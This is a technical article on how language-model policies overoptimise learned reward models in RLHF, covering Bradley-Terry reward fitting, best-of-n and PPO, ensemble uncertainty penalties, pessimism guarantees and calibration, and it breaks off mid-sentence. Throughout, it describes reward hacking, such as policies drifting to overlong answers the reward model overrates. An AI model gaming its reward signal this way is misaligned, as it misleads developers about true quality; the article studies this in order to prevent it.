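# Uncertainty-aware reward models and adversarial preference data for robust reinforcement learning from human feedback

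## How a learned reward model fails when a policy is optimised against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers collect these judgements, fit a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This allows training for qualities such as helpfulness, which nobody knows how to write down as a program. But the reward model only approximates human judgement. It gives high scores to some bad answers, and the language model tends to learn to produce them. Uncertainty-aware reward models and adversarial preference data are two ways to reduce this problem.

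Researchers call the language model in training the policy and the scoring model the reward model.

### From comparisons to a reward model

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shows the usual sequence. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model served as the reference policy, which is the starting point for later training and the fixed point for measuring how far that training drifts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking can be split into comparisons, which consist of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons.

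To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, links these numbers to the comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all comparisons of

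loss = −log P(preferred response beats the other)

A comparison has a loss of 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it. Scores therefore have no natural zero. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had to add a term to the loss to fix the zero point before they could compare scores from different reward models.

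### Maximising the score

With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy and the responses y come from π. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A policy identical to the reference policy has a KL divergence of zero. If every response the policy produces is twice as probable as it was under the reference policy, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. The objective has an exact solution, in which each response has a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so a smaller β shifts more of the probability towards the highest-scoring responses.

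No one can compute that solution directly for a language model, so developers approximate it through training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, samples responses, scores them, and changes the policy in small steps to make better-than-expected responses more likely. An extra network, the critic, estimates the expected score and is trained alongside the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and rates each by its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because GRPO rates each response only against others in its group, it often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

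Best-of-n sampling involves no training of the policy at all. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This selection still amounts to a new policy, and the standard formula for its distance from the old one is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all possible responses by score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is uniformly distributed on this scale, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at position u. The formula is the average logarithm of that second density. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) went up to n = 12,500, which is about 8.4 nats, since the logarithm of 12,500 is 9.43 and the fraction is almost exactly 1. Each further nat requires roughly 2.7 times as many samples, and generating and scoring 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts already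 took about 700 hours on A100 processors.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, which can be far lower. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that n draws almost never contain a duplicate.

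### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons does not carry over

A reward model learns from responses produced by the reference policy or another early model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that optimisation then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those in its training data. This distribution shift follows from the objective, because the policy can raise its score only by changing its responses. The shift is towards responses that score highly, either because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

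*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with answer length. Suppose the longer answer is always the better one in the comparison data. The reward model will then score longer answers higher, and the policy will move towards answers longer than any a labeller saw, including lengths at which more text no longer helps. Testing on held-out comparisons cannot catch the error, because they come from the same distribution as the training data, where longer answers are always better. Reward hacking is raising the score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better responses. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls.

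Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for the effect in human data. They trained a separate reward model on each half of their comparisons, then optimised a policy against one and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. The gap probably understates the problem, since reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

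Eisenstein's team at Google showed that reward models with nearly identical held-out accuracy can disagree about which response is best. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in random seeds. On held-out comparisons for summarisation and dialogue, the standard deviation in accuracy was below one percentage point. Yet when two of these models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of the same 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. The comparison data determined how the models scored ordinary responses but not how they scored extreme ones. The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, most of all when the KL penalty was weak.

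The penalty limits how far the policy can move into the region where the reward model is unreliable, but it does not correct the model's scores there. It also penalises every departure from the reference policy, including those that improve responses. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the compared responses often come from a model other than the reference policy, in which case the reward model may be unreliable even before the policy changes.

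### Gold reward models and the shape of overoptimisation

Finding the point at which true quality starts to fall would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues simulated the human. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a gold reward model, which stands in for human judgement, and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and set aside a tenth for testing. They then trained reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against them by best-of-n and by PPO, and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

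One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small reward model selected "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold reward model scored 0.48. With n = 100, it selected a passage about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Results on single prompts are erratic, however. With n = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, which shows that a gold reward model also makes errors.

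Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed smooth curves. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to each reward model (the paper calls them α and β). Then

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

In both formulas, a sets how fast quality improves at the start and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning form has less support. Its slope is infinite at zero, and the researchers doubt that it holds there.

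If a reward model's score were true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, each extra point of score would raise expected quality by a fixed fraction of a point, equal to the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, that is half a point. Such noise would make quality rise more slowly than the score but could not make it fall, so it does not explain the downturn that Gao and colleagues observed. They attribute it mainly to responses leaving the range of the training data, where the link between score and quality weakens.

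Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are less rare than they would be with light-tailed noise. Some policies can then reach arbitrarily high scores while being no better than the reference policy. But when they measured existing reward models, the errors looked light-tailed, so distribution shift is the likelier explanation for the declines seen so far.

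Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and smaller values of b, regularly enough that the peak could be predicted from the parameter count. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping early, halting the policy at some point on the curve without raising the curve, though this finding may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in score, so the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

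### What later work has changed

These experiments date from 2022, and their models are small by present standards. The basic pattern has since appeared in methods that train no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied overoptimisation in these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

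In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a formula for the effect of data, which the 2022 curves described only loosely. They modelled the task as picking the best of many responses whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution, using M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. They proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Raising K above log M therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation, and ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

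They tested how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and values of M from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while a linear function of M explained 57%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The square root of log M rises by about 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy.

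The most direct way to address distribution shift is to collect fresh comparisons from the current policy, and Wolf and colleagues measured how much this reduces overoptimisation. In each of four rounds, they sampled new responses from the latest policy, labelled them with a gold reward model, retrained the learned reward model and optimised the policy again. Overoptimisation fell with each round, most clearly when they kept all the earlier comparisons in the training set. Most variants improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

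There is also growing evidence against choosing reward models by accuracy alone. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' scores on its benchmark with the results of using them in PPO training. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. The policies were much worse when the reward model had a different base model from the policy or was trained on different prompts, as one would expect if the match between training data and policy matters more than a few points of accuracy.

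Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. They studied reward models that give their verdict as text, on a creative writing task, with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Reward models that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed data, but those that answered at once trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. In one reasoning model, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The two groups differed in training method as well as format, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference between them. The ranking also depends on the gold judge, as a different judge favoured the direct-answer group in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

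The same experiments cast some doubt on earlier evidence that a policy's size has little effect on when it peaks. Gao and colleagues had found that a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Under the reasoning reward models, Raychev's 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around training step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320. Both findings can be true because KL divergence and training steps measure different things, but a larger policy may reach a reward model's weak spots in less training. Larger reward models kept helping, even when they were larger than the policy.

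### Two kinds of uncertainty and two remedies

An ordinary reward model outputs one number, with no indication of how much evidence supports it. A predicted preference of 50% may mean that people are evenly split between two responses, or that the training data contained nothing like either of them.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more comparisons could reduce it. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at higher scores. They attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between very good responses, and began collecting more using newly trained policies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement or noise in human judgements. The InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, and collecting more of their votes would give a more precise estimate of their disagreement without removing it. Overoptimisation is chiefly an epistemic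 problem, because the policy moves towards responses for which comparisons are scarce. A method that confuses the two types of uncertainty will penalise a response merely because people disagree about it.

Uncertainty-aware methods discount scores that look unreliable, for instance because several separately trained reward models disagree about them. They depend on the uncertainty being high where the score is wrong, so a mistake that all the reward models share goes unpenalised. Adversarial comparisons are meant to repair the reward model itself. Developers look for responses that it gets wrong, or train another model to generate them, and add the corrected comparisons to its training data. This helps with the mistakes they find and with similar ones. The slow growth law that Aouad and colleagues derived does not cover these comparisons, because their proof assumes that whoever picks the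 pairs knows nothing about the quality of the responses. A comparison aimed at a known error could improve the reward model more than one drawn at random, but the theory does not establish how much more.

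## The mathematics of penalising uncertain rewards

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reward model scores the first slightly higher but on far less evidence. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that ordinary RLHF favours the first. A method that penalises uncertainty may favour the second, depending on how it measures uncertainty and how much it subtracts from the score.

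### Rules for combining an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. Often the members share the same comparisons and differ only in random seeds. Coste and colleagues tested three rules for turning K scores r₁, …, r_K into one:

mean rule: m = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

worst-case rule (WCO): the lowest of r₁, …, r_K

variance-penalty rule (UWO): m − λ · v, where v is the average of (rᵢ − m)²

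The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. The mean rule has no penalty, so if one of five members overrates a response by ten points, the combined score is still two points too high.

Coste and colleagues argue that the worst-case rule prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward. Under that condition, true quality can never be below the lowest score, but it can still fall towards it. Suppose one response has a true quality of 3 and a lowest score of 0, while another has a true quality of 1 and a lowest score of 1. A policy that moves from the first response to the second raises its score by one point but lowers true quality by two.

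Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance. If every score doubles, the standard deviation doubles but the variance quadruples. With a variance penalty, a value of λ that suits one ensemble can therefore be far too large for another that ranks responses identically but has more widely spread scores.

### Giving the members a common zero

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so each ensemble member's scores can include a different constant for each prompt. Suppose one member scores two responses 1 and 3, and another scores them 6 and 8. Both members put the second response exactly two points ahead, yet the lowest score for both responses comes from the first member, and the variance is 6.25 for each. The mean rule avoids this problem because the constants shift all responses to a prompt equally and leave their order unchanged.

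The term that Eisenstein and colleagues added to the loss centres the scores. For each comparison, it is

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other one, and η is a small positive number. The term pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero, so scores of 1 and 3 become roughly −1 and 1, as do scores of 6 and 8. It acts only on the training prompts, so the members' constants may differ again on unfamiliar prompts, and a variance penalty would penalise that difference as if the members disagreed about the response.

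### Deriving the rules from one formula

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three of Coste's rules from a single formula. The paper replaces the reward model's score with a probability distribution p over the rewards a response might deserve. For an ensemble of K models, p gives each model's score a probability of 1/K.

Now imagine an adversary who swaps p for another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who pays β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

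effective reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

To find the minimum, vary Q(r) at each value of r while keeping the total probability at 1. With a multiplier c for that constraint, the derivative is zero when

r + β · (log Q(r) + 1) − β · log p(r) − c = 0

The solution Q(r) is proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), so the adversary moves probability towards low rewards. Write Z for the normalising constant E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Then log(Q/p) equals −r/β − log Z, and averaging this over Q gives

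KL(Q ‖ p) = −E_Q[r]/β − log Z

Multiplying by β and adding E_Q[r] cancels the two reward terms, which leaves

effective reward = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Because the exponential function is convex, this value never exceeds the mean.

When β is large, the penalty for moving probability outweighs the adversary's gain, so the effective reward tends to the mean. When β is small, the lowest score dominates the average inside the logarithm. For K members, the effective reward lies between the lowest score and that score plus β · log K, so it tends to the worst-case rule as β shrinks.

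If p is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance-penalty rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the formula expands into a series with the same first two terms, followed by corrections for skewness and heavier tails. If the adversary's KL divergence is capped at a fixed limit instead of penalised, the reward penalty depends on the standard deviation. With a limit of ρ nats, the adversary can lower a Gaussian's mean by σ · √(2ρ), so subtracting one standard deviation corresponds to a limit of half a nat.

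Hahami and colleagues propose using the KL coefficient from policy training as β, so that developers no longer have to tune λ. They acknowledge that the two coefficients do different jobs and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some PPO runs. Using that value as β would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in their best-of-n experiments. With five ensemble members and β = 0.01, the exact formula stays within 0.02 points of the lowest score, so it is almost identical to the worst-case rule. Hahami and colleagues report no training runs that test whether using the same value for both coefficients works.

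### A worked example

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2, the variance 2.56 and the standard deviation 1.6. The worst-case rule gives −2, and subtracting one standard deviation gives −0.4. The effective reward depends on β:

| β | Adversary's probability on the score −2 | Exact effective reward | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|---|
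| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 10 the two versions nearly agree. At β = 1 the Gaussian version penalises too little, because it ignores how far the two dissenters sit below the rest. At β = 0.25 it penalises far too much, and its result lies below every member's score. It would then rank this response below one that all ten members score −3, which has no variance and so keeps its score, even though every member ranks that one lower. The exact formula can never reverse a ranking on which all the members agree.

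Adding the next term of the series does not reliably help. It brings the Gaussian version closer to the exact value at β = 10, but at β = 1 it changes the result from −0.08 to −1.10, further from the exact value of −0.46. The approximation is reliable only when β is large compared with the spread of the scores.

### The optimistic branch

Reversing the signs gives a formula in which uncertainty raises the reward:

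optimistic reward = β · log E_p[exp(r/β)]

Hahami and colleagues derive the optimistic reward by treating policy training as inference. They shift the rewards so that the highest possible value is zero, and define a response's probability of success as exp(r/β). Averaging over the uncertain reward makes this probability E_p[exp(r/β)]. Bayes' rule, with the reference policy π₀ as the prior, then gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · E_p[exp(r/β)]. The usual solution of the RLHF objective is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), and matching the two expressions gives the optimistic reward.

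In the example above, it equals 1.32, 1.78 and 1.94 at β = 10, 1 and 0.25, all above the mean of 1.2. For a Gaussian, it is μ + σ²/(2β), while the pessimistic version subtracts σ²/(2β) from μ.

So uncertainty alone does not justify a penalty. Someone who trusts the distribution p and wants the highest expected reward should use the mean, and the inference argument even favours a bonus. The case for a penalty is that p may be wrong, especially on unfamiliar responses that the policy has selected for their high scores. A bonus makes more sense while developers are still collecting comparisons, because labellers can then check the uncertain responses and correct the reward model.

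### Measuring the spread with five members

Ensembles usually have between three and ten members, which is too few to measure a variance well. If the K members were independent draws from a Gaussian, the variance estimate would have a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)). With five members, the error would be about 71%, and the estimate would be less than half the true variance about a quarter of the time. Reducing the error to 10% would take 201 members.

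The other rules are affected too. If 80% of possible reward models score a response 2 and the rest score it −2, five ensemble members drawn at random will all score it 2 about a third of the time, and every rule will then return 2 with no penalty. Optimisation may make this worse, because a policy trained to maximise the penalised score will tend to find responses whose uncertainty the ensemble has underestimated.

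With few members, the exact formula also overestimates on average, and a single low score can change the result greatly when β is small. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the Gaussian version as the default. The worked example shows that this default is risky at small β, where the Gaussian version is least accurate.

### When pessimism provably works

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, has a theory of when pessimism leads to a good policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extended this theory to human comparisons. The paper assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. In a language model, these features would be the numbers that feed into the final layer.

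Ordinary training on n comparisons gives an estimate of the weights. Around this estimate, Zhu and colleagues build an uncertainty set that contains the true weights with high probability. The set is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and wide in the others. They then judge each policy by the least favourable weights in the set:

pessimistic value = estimated value − f · ‖z‖

Here z is the policy's average feature vector minus a reference vector, and ‖z‖ is its length, with more weight on poorly covered directions. The factor f shrinks roughly as √(d/n). Doubling z doubles the penalty, so the penalty behaves like a standard deviation, not a variance.

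If the true weights lie in the set, the chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value. That pessimistic value is at least as high as the optimal policy's, because the method chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value. The optimal policy's pessimistic value is at most 2f · ‖z‖ below its true value, where z is computed for the optimal policy. The chosen policy is therefore at most 2f · ‖z‖ worse than the optimal one, so only the optimal policy needs good coverage. Bad responses can be unfamiliar, because the penalty steers the policy away from them.

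Without pessimism, more data may not help. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which picking the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average, however large the number of comparisons n. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks as 1/√n. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves a related result for DPO and similar methods, in which a single comparison involving a bad response can outweigh good coverage of the good ones. For example, a good response that wins 90 of 100 comparisons against the same opponent gets a lead of log 9, or about 2.2 points. A bad response that wins its only comparison has no finite best-fitting score, because the likelihood keeps rising as its lead grows.

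Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) removed the restriction to weighted sums in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their uncertainty set contains every reward function in a chosen class, such as neural networks, that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one. They assume the true reward belongs to this class, rewards are bounded, and the data cover the target policy. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the target policy's reward then grows as 1/ε². With a suitable reference, the resulting policy is also, with high probability, at least as good as the one that produced the compared responses.

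Both methods subtract a reference value for the same reason that ensembles need centring. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second feature but none about the first, so the score of either response alone can be arbitrarily uncertain even when the difference between their scores is well known.

These guarantees are hard to use with real language models. Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues also prove that the data must cover whole responses, not just individual steps. Because token probabilities multiply, a policy that makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as probable makes the whole response about 13,800 times as probable. The structure of the reward class can make the coverage requirement milder than this ratio suggests, but it is hard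 to check by how much.

### When every member makes the same mistake

The proofs do not apply if the true reward lies outside the uncertainty set. Suppose a response has a true reward of −2, but all ten reward models score it 2. The mean and the lowest score are both 2 and the variance is zero, so the effective reward is 2 at every β. No rule that uses only the models' scores can detect the error. More generally, if even the most pessimistic reward function in the set overrates the chosen policy by b points, the policy's guaranteed true value drops by b.

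More data of the same kind may not help. If the features cannot distinguish padding from useful content, Zhu's confidence set shrinks around the wrong weights as more comparisons are added, and the penalty shrinks with it. The same happens if labellers consistently prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones. The "true reward" in these theorems is whatever drives the labellers' choices, so the guarantee would then apply to their mistaken preferences.

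An ensemble also contains only a few of the reward functions that fit the data. In the earlier example, where the longer answer always wins, a reward function that keeps rising with length fits the comparisons as well as one that levels off just beyond the longest training answer. If the function class contains both, so does Zhan's set, and taking the minimum over that set limits the reward for very long answers. Five ensemble members trained in the same way may all keep rising with length, in which case their minimum does too.

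Even a complete uncertainty set is no safer than the class of reward models it comes from. Eisenstein and colleagues object that calculated uncertainty sets reflect only the uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons and ignore errors in what the models learned during pretraining. The reward models in their own ensembles shared several such errors.

### Guarantees that count shared errors

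Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do without an uncertainty set. They start from ε², the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, which includes errors that a whole ensemble would share. For a policy π they define coverage as

C = average over π's responses of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

The reward model's average error on the new policy's responses is then at most √(C · ε²). For example, suppose the reward model overrates one response by one point and makes no other mistakes, and the reference policy produces that response once in 1,000 samples. The mean squared error is 0.001. A policy that always produces this response has C = 1,000, so the bound is 1, which equals the actual error. This policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

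For any selection method, there is provably some problem where the loss compared with a well-covered policy is at least a quarter of √(C · ε²). Best-of-n does worse than this limit. Its bound has one term that falls as 1/n, because more samples make a good response more likely, and another that grows as √(n · ε²), because more samples also turn up more of the reward model's errors. Even with the best choice of n, the loss can scale as ε^(2/3) instead of ε. If ε is 0.001, the loss is then roughly 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants.

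The optimal rate can be reached by penalising the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2, instead of the KL divergence. The resulting method samples responses with probability proportional to π₀ times the amount by which the score exceeds a threshold, and its guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows. However, the best penalty strength depends on C and ε, and developers usually don't know either value.

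*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, applied the same idea to training. Zhu and colleagues had presented their analysis as a justification for the KL penalty, but Huang and colleagues showed that this penalty is too weak. If the range of rewards is ten times β, the policy can make a response about 22,000 times as probable as before under a KL penalty, but only about 11 times as probable under a chi-squared penalty. They changed DPO by replacing log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) and clipping large values, and proved a guarantee that requires good coverage only of the policy being matched. The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy, and its constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

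*Sail into the Headwind* nevertheless lists this modified DPO among the methods that fail in its example. The two results probably conflict because the 2024 guarantee assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy, so staying close to that policy also means staying close to the data. When the responses came from another model, as they often do, a policy can stay close to the reference policy and still favour responses that the data barely cover.

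KL penalties still have some theoretical support. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) takes the reward minus the KL penalty as the goal, rather than the reward alone. With this goal and a pessimistic reward estimate, the data needed to reach error ε grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so ten times the accuracy takes about ten times the data instead of a hundred. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a simpler kind of uncertainty estimate, penalising responses that an auxiliary network scores as unfamiliar. It proves that this improves on best-of-n, though only in a deliberately simplified model.

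### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

A reward model's errors are heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability of an error above x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) as x grows. The failure that Kwa and colleagues proved for such errors requires almost no drift, because some policies reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction leaves almost all responses unchanged and raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Suppose the reference policy's scores exceed x with probability x⁻³ for every x above 1. With c = 1 and t = 1,000, the average score rises by about 1.5 points, while the KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.013 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.00003 nats. A larger c gives a larger gain. In both examples, at least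 99.9% of responses still come from the reference policy's usual range, so if true quality is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. If scores instead exceed x with probability exp(−x), the same construction with c = 1 gives a divergence of about 1 nat, however high the threshold.

The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. This can fail without independence. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, where its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all extremely high scores then come from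 these middling responses, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot push average quality much above 1. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, even though the reward models that Kwa's team tested looked light-tailed.

Their evidence on real reward models is limited. The scores that one 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 generated responses looked roughly normal, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring text, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. A policy that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, which is very little for 13 nats of KL divergence.

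An ensemble would make extreme errors rarer but not necessarily remove the heavy tail. If five members had independent errors that each exceeded x with probability x⁻³, the lowest of the five would exceed x with probability x⁻¹⁵. That distribution is still heavy-tailed, so the theorem still applies. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but also removes any incentive to improve beyond the cap.

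## Do uncertainty estimates identify the reward model's mistakes?

Subtracting an uncertainty penalty helps only if the responses that the reward model overrates also have high uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that the reward model's error never exceeds some function of the measured uncertainty. Researchers can check how well this assumption holds without training a policy by comparing the reward model's errors with its uncertainty on responses whose quality is already known.

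### What calibration measures

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the reward model's predictions by stated probability and compute

ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |frequency of being right − average stated probability|

For example, if a reward model gives its favoured response a 90% chance of being preferred in each of 100 comparisons, and labellers agree in 75 of them, the gap between predicted and actual agreement is 0.15.

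A reward model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its correct predictions from its wrong ones. For example, if the order of the two responses is random, a model that always gives the first response a 50% chance of being preferred has an ECE of zero. ECE also does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

An uncertainty penalty most needs to separate accurate reward scores from inaccurate ones among responses to the same prompt, because best-of-n and GRPO compare those responses. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the uses of uncertainty in language models, describes a similar problem in reasoning tasks, where confidence scores that are well calibrated overall often fail to separate right from wrong answers to a single question.

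### Four ways to produce an uncertainty estimate

*RewardUQ* (2026), from a group at ETH Zurich, compares four common designs for uncertainty-aware reward models. Each gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u. All four start from the embedding z, the list of numbers that a language model computes for a prompt and response just before its output layer.

The kind of ensemble that needs the least compute puts several small networks, called heads, on one frozen language model. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units and its own random starting weights. The score is the mean of their outputs, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation. The training loss pulls each head towards its own starting weights to keep the heads different from one another. The loss also includes the centring term that Eisenstein and colleagues introduced. The language model runs only once per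 response, but every head receives the same embedding. If a good response and a bad one have the same embedding, each head therefore gives them the same score.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the ensemble members differ throughout the network. A LoRA adapter freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, adding their product to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank-16 adapter, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *RewardUQ* trains eight adapters, each with its own linear head, and again takes the mean and standard deviation of their scores. Scoring a response now takes eight passes through the language model, one for each adapter.

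Monte Carlo dropout gets many scores from one trained model by repeatedly setting a random selection of the numbers in z to zero. *RewardUQ* applies it to a policy trained with DPO, whose implicit reward is a multiple of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. The score and uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation over 20 random selections. The standard deviation depends partly on the dropout rate, which *RewardUQ* varied between 1% and 10%. At a rate close to zero, the standard deviation would almost vanish, however few comparisons the model was trained on.

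The Bayesian linear head has no ensemble. Its score is a weighted sum of the numbers in z, and it treats the weights as uncertain, starting from a Gaussian distribution that the comparisons then narrow. The uncertainty is

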